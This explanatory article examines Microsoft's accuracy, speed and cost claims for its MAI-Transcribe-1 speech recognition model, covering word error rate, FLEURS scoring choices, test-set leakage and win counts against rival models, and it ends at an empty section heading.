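# MAI-Transcribe-1: Microsoft's accuracy, speed and cost figures for its speech recognition model

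## What Microsoft released in April 2026 and what it claimed

MAI-Transcribe-1 is a speech recognition model that Microsoft released on April 2, 2026. Speech recognition (or speech-to-text) models turn spoken audio into written text. Businesses use them to subtitle videos, write up meetings and search recordings of customer calls, and voice assistants depend on them to transcribe spoken requests. Microsoft offered MAI-Transcribe-1 through Azure, its cloud computing service, and at launch published its own figures for the model's accuracy in 25 languages, speed and running cost.

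### Batch and streaming transcription

Batch transcription works on a finished recording, while streaming transcription produces text as the speaker talks. Batch is easier because later words often resolve an earlier ambiguity. In "they left their coats", for example, "their" sounds the same as "there", but the word "coats" shows which is meant. A streaming model has to display a guess before "coats" is spoken, then either keep it or revise it.

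MAI-Transcribe-1 is a batch model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026) lists real-time transcription under "out of scope use cases", but also recommends the model for live captions at online events and for transcribing customer calls "in real time". For captions, it advises developers to cut the incoming audio into short chunks and submit each one as a complete recording, which allows a batch model to handle live audio. The captions then lag behind the speaker by at least the length of a chunk, and the model has no access to the audio after a cut, even when the cut falls mid-sentence. Microsoft AI's launch post, *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026), also recommends the model for real-time tasks because of its low latency (the delay between sending audio and receiving text).

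### Word error rate

The usual measure of accuracy is word error rate, or WER. Scoring starts from a reference transcript, a text of the recording that a person has checked. A program lines up the model's transcript with the reference, using as few corrections as possible, and counts the substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), the deletions (a missing word) and the insertions (an extra word). The rate is then:

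WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference transcript

If a caller says "please change my flight to the thirteenth of next month" and the model returns "please change flight to the thirtieth of next month okay", the transcript has one deletion ("my"), one substitution ("thirtieth" for "thirteenth") and one insertion ("okay"). Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%.

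A lower score is better, and zero means a perfect match. The score can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but don't add to the number of reference words. A model that added twenty invented words to a correct transcript of a ten-word sentence would score 200%. The formula also gives every error the same weight. In the example, losing "my" does no harm, but "thirtieth" would put the caller on the wrong flight.

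Microsoft reported an average word error rate of 3.8% for MAI-Transcribe-1, or about one error in every 26 words. At a speaking pace of 150 words a minute, that would be five or six errors a minute.

### The model at launch

MAI-Transcribe-1 came from the Superintelligence team at Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman's division. The technology news site VentureBeat, drawing on an interview with Suleyman about the launch, reported that he set up the team in late 2025, after Microsoft renegotiated a contract with OpenAI that had kept it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. Suleyman said in the interview that ten people had built "the audio model", and attributed most of its gains in speed, efficiency and accuracy to its architecture and training data. Microsoft launched two other models the same day: MAI-Voice-1 for generating speech and MAI-Image-2 for generating images.

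*Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), a post on the blog of Microsoft's platform for building with AI models, announced all three models as public previews. In its Foundry documentation, Microsoft defines preview models as experimental, which means that their weights and programming interfaces may change and that they may never reach general release. In its instructions for the transcription models, Microsoft adds that the preview comes without a service-level agreement (a contractual promise about availability) and advises against using it in production. By launch day, the company had nonetheless begun phased rollouts of MAI-Transcribe-1 in Copilot's voice mode and in Microsoft Teams.

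The model accepts WAV, MP3 and FLAC files. VentureBeat gave the size limit at launch as 200 MB; by June, Microsoft's documentation put it at 300 MB. The 25 languages are:

- from Europe, English, German, Dutch, Danish, Swedish, Norwegian Bokmål, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Romanian, Polish, Czech, Russian, Finnish and Hungarian;
- from elsewhere, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

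Microsoft's April model card gives the number of supported languages as 25 but lists only 24. The missing one is Norwegian Bokmål, which is among the original 25 listed in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026), which covers the next version. In *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*, Suleyman (2026) described the languages as the top 25 by use of Microsoft products. The model identifies the language automatically, but a developer can also specify it in advance with a language code.

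The April release lacked three common functions, including streaming and diarization, and Microsoft listed all three as planned. Diarization means working out which speaker said which words. Without it, a phone call between a customer and an agent is transcribed as continuous text that doesn't show who is talking. Microsoft's sample output for the model contains the length of the recording and a single block of text, and the field that holds speaker labels and timings in a later version is empty.

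The third gap was keyword biasing, which Microsoft also calls context or entity biasing. A customer supplies a list of words likely to come up, such as product names, drug names or staff surnames, and the model becomes more likely to output them when they fit the audio. General-purpose models tend to miss these words, since a rare surname often sounds like a more common word.

### The headline figures

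Microsoft made its claims in several documents, and Suleyman added to them in the VentureBeat interview. In the table below, FLEURS is a public test set of sentences read aloud in about 100 languages, and Azure Fast is Microsoft's name for the fast transcription service it already sold. "GPU cost" is what the model's operator spends on GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and is separate from the price a customer pays.

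| Subject | Claim in April 2026 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Average WER on FLEURS, 25 languages | 3.8%, the lowest of the models compared | VentureBeat, citing Microsoft; ranking also in the launch post by Microsoft AI |
| First places on FLEURS | 11 of 25 languages | Suleyman; Moneypenny |
| Batch speed | 2.5 times that of Azure Fast | Launch post by Microsoft AI; Suleyman |
| GPU cost | About 50% below "leading alternatives" | Moneypenny |
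| Number of GPUs | Half as many as "the state-of-the-art competition" | Suleyman's interview with VentureBeat |
| Price to customers | $0.36 per hour of audio | Model card by Microsoft AI |
| Noisy audio | No figure; three sample recordings | Launch post by Microsoft AI |

The three short recordings in the last row are of a traveller in a café asking to change a flight, an office conversation that switches between Spanish and English, and someone at a concert asking for an agent to buy tickets. Microsoft printed the model's transcript of each.

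### The models that followed

Microsoft replaced MAI-Transcribe-1 quickly. Four more models followed within eight months, and the functions missing in April arrived in those models.

- **June 2, 2026: MAI-Transcribe-1.5.** In the launch post, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026), the company raised the number of languages to 43. Of the 18 new ones, ten are languages of South Asia, among them Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, and eight are European. This version introduced keyword biasing, with up to 200 terms, and a choice between a tidied transcript and a verbatim one that keeps the filler words. It still had no diarization.
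- **September 3, 2026: MAI-Transcribe-2.** Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) covers 60 languages. The model added diarization and word-level timestamps, which mark when in the recording each word occurs.
- **October 1, 2026: MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming.** Microsoft announced it in Microsoft AI's *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026). According to the comparison on the company's product page, Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2*, the streaming model handles the same number of languages as version 2 but has no diarization, word-level timestamps or keyword biasing.
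- **December 3, 2026: MAI-Transcribe-2.5.** In Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), the company announced a public preview with 65 languages and room for up to 10,000 bias keywords.

A customer who wanted all three functions Microsoft had promised in April therefore had to wait six months and use two models: version 2 for speaker labels and keywords, and the streaming model for live text.

### When Microsoft retired version 1

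In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation still listed MAI-Transcribe-1 as a supported model alongside version 1.5, with no retirement date. Sources outside the company give different dates. Mboizi (2026), in *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Transcribe-2 for Faster, Cheaper Transcription*, wrote on September 9 that Microsoft had deprecated version 1 toward the end of August and still supported version 1.5. LLM Reference, a website that tracks AI models, lists version 1 as "Retired September 15, 2026" in its entry *MAI-Transcribe-1* but cites no source.

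Both dates could be right, because Microsoft treats "deprecated" and "retired" as separate stages. According to its guide to model lifecycles, a deprecated model accepts no new deployments, but existing ones keep working until the retirement date, after which requests to the model return an error. On this reading, Microsoft closed version 1 to new deployments in late August, days before it launched version 2, and switched version 1 off on September 15. This sequence is plausible, but neither outside source cites a Microsoft notice that would confirm it.

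The main evidence against a September retirement is weak. Microsoft's Foundry catalog entry for the model, *MAI-Transcribe-1*, still carried the label "Preview" in late November. But the entry also repeated the April list of 24 languages and described streaming and diarization as "coming soon", weeks after Microsoft had released both in other models. Microsoft appears not to have updated the text since the spring, so the label probably dates from then.

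Version 1 most likely went out of service on September 15, 2026, though LLM Reference is the only source for the exact day. If so, outsiders can no longer check the April figures by rerunning the model, because Microsoft never released its weights.

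## How the FLEURS test turns recordings into an error rate

In 2022, researchers at Google and Meta published FLEURS, the test set Microsoft used for its 25-language accuracy figures. It covers 102 languages, and the recordings and matching texts are free to download, so anyone can run the test. But testers don't all score it the same way, so two of them can get different error rates from the same transcripts.

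### The sentences and the speakers

The sentences come from FLoRes-101, an older test set for machine translation. Its makers took 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia, on subjects such as nature, politics, travel and sport, and had translators put them into 101 other languages. They kept some of the sentences private. *FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses the other 2,009 for speech: 1,509 for training models, 150 for tuning them during development and 350 for testing. Finnish and Thai scores, for example, are therefore based on translations of the same test sentences.

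Three native speakers read each sentence in each language. Other workers then checked whether each recording matched its text, and the team threw out those that didn't. In the first release, about 21.5% of the sentences had no valid recording. A language can have at most 1,050 test recordings (350 sentences, three readers), and most have fewer. Conneau and colleagues report 987 hours of training speech and 283 hours of test speech in total. The test speech averages a little under three hours per language.

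The FLEURS test is small. Its 25 Western European languages have about 443,000 words of test text in total, or an average of 17,700 each. In one of these languages, a gap of 0.1 percentage points between two models' error rates is a difference of about 18 word errors.

Some speakers recorded in quiet places and others in noisy ones, and the team left the audio as it was. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the training and development sets share speakers, but under both, nobody who read test sentences also read training sentences.

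In every recording, one person reads a prepared text for less than 30 seconds. Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, audited FLEURS at Google with the help of native speakers and found mostly formal, encyclopedic sentences, unlike everyday conversation. The Arabic portion has the language code for Egyptian Arabic, but 98.6% of its sentences are in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing and official speech. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaSpeechBench*, tested a range of speech recognition systems on both varieties. The best error rate was 7.8% on FLEURS Arabic and 37.1% on Egyptian speech from YouTube, although the YouTube clips were also spontaneous and often noisy.

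### Transcribing the recording

The model first turns a recording into text, and the tester must decide whether to specify the language beforehand. If the model has to identify the language itself, a mistake can ruin the transcript. Spoken Urdu sounds much like Hindi, and the baseline model that Conneau and colleagues trained often transcribed Urdu in the Hindi script. On Urdu, it got about 83% of the characters wrong.

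Telling a model which language a recording is in usually lowers its error rate, but not always. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, tested Google's Gemma 4 models on 50 languages with little recorded speech. Two of the models had error rates about eight points lower when the prompt named the language. But on Malay recordings, OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper had an error rate of 8.9% when it detected the language itself and 14.9% when Zolkepli specified Malay, because it then translated the English words that Malay speakers mix into their sentences.

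### Normalizing both texts

Next, the tester rewrites the model's transcript and the reference transcript in one format, a step known as text normalization. Suppose a speaker reads "The hotel has 25 rooms, and breakfast is always included." The model returns "the hotel has twenty-five rooms and breakfast is also included". It misheard one word in ten, but its score depends on the normalization:

| What the tester does before comparing the texts | Errors | WER |
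|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 50% |
| Removes capitals and punctuation, and replaces hyphens with spaces | 3 | 30% |
| Also converts number words to digits | 1 | 10% |

In the second row, "twenty five" against "25" counts as one wrong word and one extra word. FLEURS provides both the original text of each sentence and a normalized version in lower case without punctuation, but the tester still has to put the model's output in the same form as the version used for comparison. This matters for MAI-Transcribe-1 because it produces formatted text. The sample transcripts that Microsoft AI published in April have capitals, commas and times such as "10 p.m."

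Normalization rules that work for English can damage words in other languages. Many testers use the normalizer that OpenAI wrote for Whisper. For English, it has detailed rules, including one that expands contractions. For other languages, it replaces whole classes of characters with spaces, including one that contains the vowel signs of Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Thai. This splits the Hindi word for "example", उदाहरण, into उद and हरण.

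The damage lowers the error rate. The normalizer deletes vowel signs from both texts, so a wrong vowel sign no longer counts as a mistake. It also breaks the sentence into more "words", so one wrong consonant affects a smaller share of them. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) measured the effect on FLEURS with versions of Whisper that other developers had adapted to single languages. Normalization cut the word error rate by 4.5 points in English and 3.2 in Finnish, about what removing punctuation and capitals should do. It cut the rate by 10.7 points in Hindi, 21.3 in Tamil and 34.1 in Malayalam.

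Of the three Indian languages, MAI-Transcribe-1 supports only Hindi. A change of 10.7 points in one language would move a 25-language average by 0.4 points. However, an accurate model makes fewer errors that the normalizer can mask. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping the vowel signs, as Zolkepli did.

### Counting words or characters

A scoring program then aligns the two texts and counts the errors. It can compute a word error rate only if the text is divided into words, and Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words.

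If a model transcribes the Chinese sentence 我明天去北京 ("I'm going to Beijing tomorrow") with "today" instead of "tomorrow", it gets one character wrong, 今 for 明. The error rate is 100% if the program treats the unbroken sentence as a single word, and 25% if a separate program first splits the sentence into its four words. The character error rate (CER), which uses the WER formula with characters in place of words, is one in six, or 17%.

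Conneau and colleagues recommended counting errors by character for every language in FLEURS, partly because Japanese and Korean transcripts use spaces inconsistently. Most companies instead count errors by word and switch to characters for some languages, but they don't agree on which languages. For example, Tu and colleagues scored FLEURS by character in Japanese and Korean but by word in Thai.

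Character and word error rates can differ widely for the same transcripts, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. On Zolkepli's 50 languages, the best system had a character error rate of 9.8% and a word error rate of 34.4%. If switching from characters to words added five percentage points each to the Chinese, Japanese and Thai scores, a 25-language average would rise by 0.6 points.

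Some languages also have more than one correct spelling or script. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Lau and colleagues give an eight-word sentence in which four words differ between the two, so a faultless transcript in the wrong standard would have a 50% error rate. FLEURS labels its Norwegian sentences as Bokmål, but the audit classed only 72.7% of them that way. Another 8.8% were Nynorsk, 9.3% were a mixture, and the rest could have been either.

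Differences in script can also raise the error rate. In the Odia part of FLEURS, Whisper wrote some words in Latin letters. *SN-WER* (2026), a proposal for scoring Indian languages, reports that Whisper's error rate fell from 113% to 102% once the scoring ignored the difference in script, so most of the errors were real.

### Errors in the reference

In FLEURS, speakers read sentences aloud, and the text they read from is the reference transcript. If a speaker says "a" where the text has "the" and the checker misses it, a model's correct transcription of "a" counts as an error.

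In *FLEURS-Kobani* (2026), an extension of FLEURS to Northern Kurdish, checkers marked about a third of 7,897 recordings as low quality. Many recordings had cut-off words, heavy background noise or mispronunciations, but few speakers had read the wrong sentence. The checkers accepted more than one pronunciation of foreign names because speakers read them differently. These names come from the original FLEURS sentences, so speakers of other languages had to guess at them too.

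The original set also contains bad recordings. Lau and colleagues cite a public complaint from April 2023 about a large number of incorrect audio samples. They also found that speech made up less than half of the Danish audio, and traced this to training recordings in which the speaker was too far from the microphone. The Danish test recordings may not have the same fault.

An error in the reference transcript counts against every model that gets the word right. *ASR in German* (2022) gives an example from outside FLEURS, in which the reference had "warteten" (waited) and every model wrote "warten" (wait). A person who listened again confirmed "warten", so every model had been marked wrong for a correct word. If 1% of the reference words were wrong, a perfect transcript would still have an error rate of about 1%, which is more than a quarter of the 3.8% that Microsoft reported for MAI-Transcribe-1.

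### Averaging over recordings and languages

There are two common ways to combine the recordings' error counts into a single error rate. Suppose a model makes two errors in a five-word recording and one error in a 45-word recording.

- **Mean per recording:** the rates are 40% and 2.2%, and their average is 21.1%.
- **Pooled:** the model made three errors in 50 words, which is 6%.

The first method gives every recording the same weight, while the second gives every word the same weight. On FLEURS the gap should be far smaller than in this example, since the speakers read full sentences. Lau and colleagues put the median recording at 9 to 24 seconds, depending on the language. The per-recording mean can also be the lower of the two figures, if a model does worse on long sentences than on short ones.

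Speech models sometimes repeat a phrase over and over, which can distort the results of both methods because each repeated word counts as an insertion. In a language with 700 test recordings, a single transcript with an error rate of 2,000% would add almost three points to the mean. Zolkepli found that a few such loops could move a language's score by tens of points, and so capped each recording's error rate at 100%. Without that cap, the same transcripts would give a higher figure.

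The last step is to average the error rates over languages, so the result depends heavily on which languages are included. The baseline model of Conneau and colleagues had a character error rate of 9.9% in Eastern European languages and 24.6% in the group with Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Microsoft's averages therefore can't be compared across versions. Version 1 averaged 3.8% over 25 languages, while version 2 averaged 5.2% over 60, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026). Version 2 isn't necessarily less accurate, because the added languages may be harder.

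### What Microsoft disclosed about its scoring

Microsoft published a short note on method with version 2.5 in December 2026. The note defines the FLEURS figure as the "mean per-example word error rate" on the test split, averaged across 64 of the model's 65 supported languages. Microsoft left out Serbian because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and different models choose different scripts. A correct transcript in the other alphabet would be marked wrong on nearly every word. A Serbian error rate of 100% would have raised Microsoft's average from 4.5% to 6.0%, so the exclusion is reasonable, and Microsoft disclosed it.

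The three April documents on Microsoft AI's website have no such note for version 1. Microsoft AI gives the FLEURS result in the model card and launch post without describing the scoring. Suleyman's announcement has two footnotes, one on how Microsoft picked the 25 languages and one on the model's rankings.

| Scoring choice | Version 1 (model card and two posts) | Version 2 (model card) | Version 2.5 (announcement) |
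|---|---|---|---|
| Part of FLEURS | Not stated | Test split | Test split |
| Language given to the model | Not stated | No, the model detects it | Not stated |
| Text normalization | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Characters for Chinese, Japanese or Thai | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Averaging over recordings | Not stated | Not stated | Mean per recording |
| Languages in the average | 25 | 60 | 64, without Serbian |

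Microsoft may have scored version 1 the same way as version 2.5, but these documents don't confirm it. The Serbian exclusion can't have affected the April figure, because version 1 did not support Serbian. The missing normalization rules matter more, because without them an outsider who ran the same model on the same recordings could not expect to get exactly 3.8%.

### How test sentences leak into training data

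If a model has been trained on the test material, its score can overstate how well it will do on other recordings. Training on FLEURS's training split is legitimate, since Conneau and colleagues made it for that purpose. But anyone can download the test split from the same place, so a model could be trained on that too. In the data tool that NVIDIA documents in *fleurs dataset*, for example, a developer chooses between the training, development and test splits with a single setting.

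Developers can also include test recordings in their data without knowing it, because other collections contain copies. Zolkepli built training and test sets from a public speech collection with 121.8 million entries and found that parts of it were repackaged FLEURS. Of the 1,250 clips in the new test set, 151 were FLEURS recordings. In Tajik, 181 of 200 FLEURS test clips had a sentence that also occurred in the training clips. Zolkepli found the copies by matching sentences and comparing the lengths of the recordings, which agreed to within 0.02 seconds. Only four of the 11 shared languages were left for a clean check on FLEURS, and of those, MAI-Transcribe-1 supports only Finnish.

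A test's sentences can also leak into training data without their recordings. Many newer speech recognition systems contain a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of web text before it processes any audio. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, for sentences from two other speech tests. Nearly a third of the English test and development sentences in one of them, a set of volunteer recordings called Common Voice, appeared word for word in the Pile's Wikipedia articles. The English sentences in FLEURS also come from Wikipedia, so they could leak in the same way.

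To measure the effect, Tseng and colleagues trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether their training text included test sentences from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. They then built speech recognizers on these models. The recognizers with leaked text assigned higher probabilities to the leaked sentences, but their error rates barely changed. On one set of leaked sentences the rate fell from 3.94% to 3.50%, and on a harder set it rose from 6.85% to 6.97%. Leaked text seems to affect error rates little. The experiment did not cover leaked audio paired with its transcript, which gives a model much more to memorize.

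Most research so far on contamination with FLEURS's own sentences is about translation. Developers openly trained the language model Bloomz on FLORES, the family of translation tests that includes FLoRes-101. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) compares Bloomz with Llama 3.1, which had no reports of such training. But *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 as contaminated with FLORES too, so it may not be a clean model for comparison.

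*Cultivar* (2026) describes a more direct test of memorization, using FLORES sentences rewritten to suit other places and cultures. A model that had memorized the originals might put the old words back into its translations. Most models did so less than 1% of the time, and there was no direct evidence of memorized text. Two models scored over eight points lower on the altered sentences than on the originals in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The other models' scores changed by less than two points. The two models may have been overfitted to FLORES, or they may just handle unfamiliar names and places badly.

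Proving that a model was trained on test data usually requires the developer to disclose what data it used. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) identifies a speech model whose documentation lists a Swiss German test set among the data used to train and evaluate it. Companies that sell speech recognition rarely publish that much. For this reason, *PazaBench* (2026), a comparison of speech models on African languages, recommends reading scores on public test sets as relative rankings. Those rankings are useful only if leakage has affected all the models about equally. Tu and colleagues instead collected YouTube recordings from the previous year, which older models are unlikely to have trained on.

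None of these studies tested MAI-Transcribe-1, and neither they nor Microsoft's documents contain evidence that the company trained it on FLEURS test material. But outsiders can't rule it out, because Microsoft AI's model card doesn't describe the training data. The same is true of most of the commercial models Microsoft compared it with.

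## How MAI-Transcribe-1 compared with its rivals on FLEURS

In April 2026, Microsoft compared MAI-Transcribe-1 on FLEURS with four other models: OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, another OpenAI model that Microsoft called "GPT-Transcribe", ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, and one of Google's Gemini models. MAI-Transcribe-1 had the lowest average word error rate of the five across 25 languages, but it came first in only 11 of them. Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe each matched or beat it in 10 languages.

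### The average over 25 languages

On launch day, journalists gave two values for the average error rate, which differ by one error per thousand words. VentureBeat and The AI Economy's *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) put it at 3.8%, while SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new high-speed voice and image models* (2026) put it at 3.9%. Microsoft's own April documents show the averages only in a chart image. Microsoft's web page about the next version, *MAI-Transcribe-1.5*, later used the higher value, describing the error rate on FLEURS as improving "from 3.9% to 3.7%". An unrounded average near 3.85% could explain both values, but Microsoft hasn't commented on the difference.

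The same chart shows the rivals' averages, but neither Microsoft's April text nor the press reports give them as numbers, so the size of Microsoft's lead in April is unclear.

Microsoft published the error rates for individual languages only as chart images, with no printed values, so the widest and narrowest gaps can't be listed here. The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-1 runs 2.5x faster than its predecessor* reproduces one of the charts with a caption that puts the model ahead in "most of the 25 languages", but by Microsoft's count it led in 11 (44%).

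### Wins by language

VentureBeat reported the number of languages in which MAI-Transcribe-1 had a lower error rate than each rival:

| Rival | MAI-Transcribe-1 ahead | Rival level or ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini | 22 | 3 |
| Scribe v2 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-Transcribe | 15 | 10 |

A footnote to Suleyman's announcement indirectly confirms the first two rows. According to the footnote, the model ranked first in 11 languages, beat Whisper in the remaining 14, and beat Gemini in 11 of those 14. Ranking first in a language means beating every rival there, so the model beat Whisper in 11 + 14 = 25 languages and Gemini in 11 + 11 = 22.

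The footnote leaves out Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe, the two rivals that did best against Microsoft's model. By VentureBeat's count, MAI-Transcribe-1 beat Scribe v2 in 15 languages, including the 11 where it ranked first. In the other 14 languages, it won four times and lost ten times, assuming no ties. The figures for GPT-Transcribe are the same.

These numbers also limit how often both rivals beat MAI-Transcribe-1 in the same language:

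1. Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe had ten wins each, or 20 in total, and all of them fell within the same 14 languages. At least 20 − 14 = 6 languages must therefore appear on both lists.
2. In each of the 14 languages, at least one rival beat MAI-Transcribe-1. Whisper never did, and Gemini did in only three. Scribe v2, GPT-Transcribe or both must have done so in the other 11 or more.
3. If the 20 wins covered at least 11 languages, at most 20 − 11 = 9 languages can appear on both lists.

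Both rivals therefore beat MAI-Transcribe-1 in six to nine languages. The two extremes look like this:

| Which rivals beat MAI-Transcribe-1 | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both Scribe v2 and GPT-Transcribe | 6 languages | 9 languages |
| Scribe v2 but not GPT-Transcribe | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-Transcribe but not Scribe v2 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini alone | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

In those six to nine languages, Microsoft's model ranked third at best. It was never last, because it always beat Whisper. The four rivals beat it 23 times (10 + 10 + 3 + 0), so its average rank over the 25 languages was 1 + 23/25, or about 1.9 out of five. It also had more first places than any other model, since a rival could come first only in a language where it beat MAI-Transcribe-1, and no rival did that more than ten times.

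All of this assumes that no two models tied. Ties are quite possible if Microsoft rounded the scores to one decimal place before counting, and it didn't explain how it treated them. If there were ties, some of the ten "losses" to each rival could be draws, and the overlap could fall outside the range of six to nine.

### First on average, but in only 11 languages

A win count gives a lead of 0.1 percentage points the same weight as a lead of five points, while an average takes the size of each lead into account. A model can therefore have the best average without winning most languages. In this invented example, model A has roughly the same share of first places and wins as MAI-Transcribe-1:

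| Language | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% | B |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.5% | B |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% | C |
| 4 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 6.3% | A |
| 5 | 4.0% | 5.1% | 6.5% | A |
| Average | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.6% | A |

Model A comes first in only the last two of the five languages, but it has the best average because it wins those two by more than a point and loses the others by 0.4 points or less.

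MAI-Transcribe-1 beat Scribe v2 in 15 languages and lost in ten, so it would have the lower average error rate as long as its mean losing margin was less than 1.5 times its mean winning margin. A single language can also account for a large part of a lead. If a rival matched MAI-Transcribe-1 in 24 languages and had an error rate ten percentage points higher in the 25th, its average would be 0.4 points higher.

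The average is a reasonable guide for a company that handles calls in many languages, but a company that transcribes only Danish needs the Danish score. MAI-Transcribe-1 was the best of the five in fewer than half of the languages.

### Whether chance could explain the win counts

Two equally accurate models would rarely split 25 languages evenly, so some uneven results are due to luck. A sign test gives a rough idea of how uneven a result has to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. It treats each language as a fair coin toss between the two models and calculates the probability, called the p-value, of a split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction.

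Wins and losses across 25 languages can fall in 2^25, or 33,554,432, possible sequences. A model wins 22 or more languages in 2,626 of them. Doubling that number to include equally lopsided results in the rival's favour, then dividing by the total, gives a p-value of about 0.00016. A model wins 15 or more languages in 7,119,516 sequences, and the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.42.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 22 wins against Gemini, and even less likely to explain the 25 against Whisper. But two equally good models would split 15 to 10, or more unevenly, about 42% of the time, so the counts alone don't show that MAI-Transcribe-1 was better than Scribe v2 or GPT-Transcribe. It would have needed at least 18 wins out of 25 for a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

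The sign test ignores the margins that gave Microsoft's model the best average. A test that also uses them, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, might show a clear lead over Scribe v2, but it requires the error rates for each language.

The coin-toss assumption also treats the languages as independent, which they aren't. Danish, Swedish and Norwegian are closely related, and a model that does well in one will probably do well in the others. The FLEURS sentences are also translations of one another, so an awkward foreign name can cause errors in many languages at once. The 25 languages therefore provide less evidence than 25 independent trials would, and the true p-values are higher. The Gemini result would still be statistically significant if the languages were equivalent to only 16 independent trials and Microsoft's model won 14 of them, with a p-value of about 0.004.

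Each language's score is also subject to sampling error. If each word were an independent trial, an error rate of 3.8% on about 17,700 test words, the Western European average, would have a standard error (the typical variation from one sample of speech to another) of about 0.14 percentage points. The average over 25 such languages would have a standard error of only about 0.03 points. Both figures are too low because errors cluster in difficult sentences, but the average still varies much less than the score for a single language. A half-point lead in the average would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, even if chance could explain many of the wins in individual languages.

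### Which Gemini and GPT models Microsoft tested

The win counts are hard to interpret without knowing which models MAI-Transcribe-1 beat, and Microsoft was inconsistent about two of them. Microsoft AI called the Google model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in its launch post but Gemini 3.1 Flash in the model card of the same date. Suleyman and Moneypenny also called it Gemini 3.1 Flash in their footnotes, and VentureBeat used both names in one article.

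The Google model was almost certainly Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google introduced on March 3, a month before Microsoft's launch (Google, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, 2026). A late-June copy of Google's developer documentation, kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), has pages for Flash-Lite and for versions of 3.1 Flash that handle live conversation and speech generation, but none for a plain "Gemini 3.1 Flash". In its June model card for version 1.5, Microsoft AI listed the Google rival as "Gemini-flash-lite".

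The name "GPT-Transcribe" causes more confusion, because OpenAI later released a different model under it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe* announces both as new models, and Microsoft's catalog entry *gpt-transcribe* dates the version July 28, 2026, almost four months after Microsoft's comparison. The Decoder, in an article on the new model, identified its predecessor as GPT-4o Transcribe, which was about a year old.

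Microsoft most likely tested that predecessor in April. In June, Microsoft AI named GPT-4o-Transcribe as a rival in the speed comparison for version 1.5. In the same post, the accuracy chart's alternative text (a written description for blind readers) lists "3.1 Flash Lite" and "GPT-4o Transcribe". This text is badly garbled. MAI-Transcribe appears as "MALT Transcribe" and Scribe as "Sonix", and the language count is 32 when the test covered 43. It also lists GPT-4o with the lowest error rates in most languages, which seems inconsistent with the model card, where OpenAI's model has the highest average error rate of the four. The text is unreliable on the results, but the exact names of two real products probably didn't appear in it by chance.

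Of the four rivals, one was Google's budget model and two were older OpenAI models. OpenAI released Whisper-large-v3 in 2023, so beating it 25 times out of 25 is little evidence of how Microsoft's model compared with the best of 2026. Google described Flash-Lite as its "fastest and most cost-efficient Gemini 3 series model". The comparison is fair because both models are meant for large volumes of work, but the 22 wins against Flash-Lite don't show that Microsoft's model would beat Google's stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pro was already available when MAI-Transcribe-1 launched, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it just ahead of Microsoft's model in English at the time.

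A later test suggests that a stronger Google model would have been much harder to beat. In *微软最强转录 AI 模型*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) gave FLEURS averages over 60 languages for MAI-Transcribe-2 and its rivals. Microsoft's model scored 5.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.3% when the tester specified the language. When the models had to detect the language themselves, Microsoft's score stayed the same and Google's rose to 5.8%, so most of Microsoft's lead came from language detection. However, Microsoft AI named the Google rival as Gemini 3.5 Transcribe when it launched MAI-Transcribe-2, so it is uncertain which Google model produced these scores.

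The April comparison also left out some recent competitors. The Decoder noted that the AI companies Cohere and Mistral had just released open-source models "that perform at a similar level". The published comparison shows that MAI-Transcribe-1 had the best average among five models, which is a narrower claim than Microsoft AI's description of it as "the most accurate transcription model in the world across 25 languages".

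### How Microsoft chose the languages

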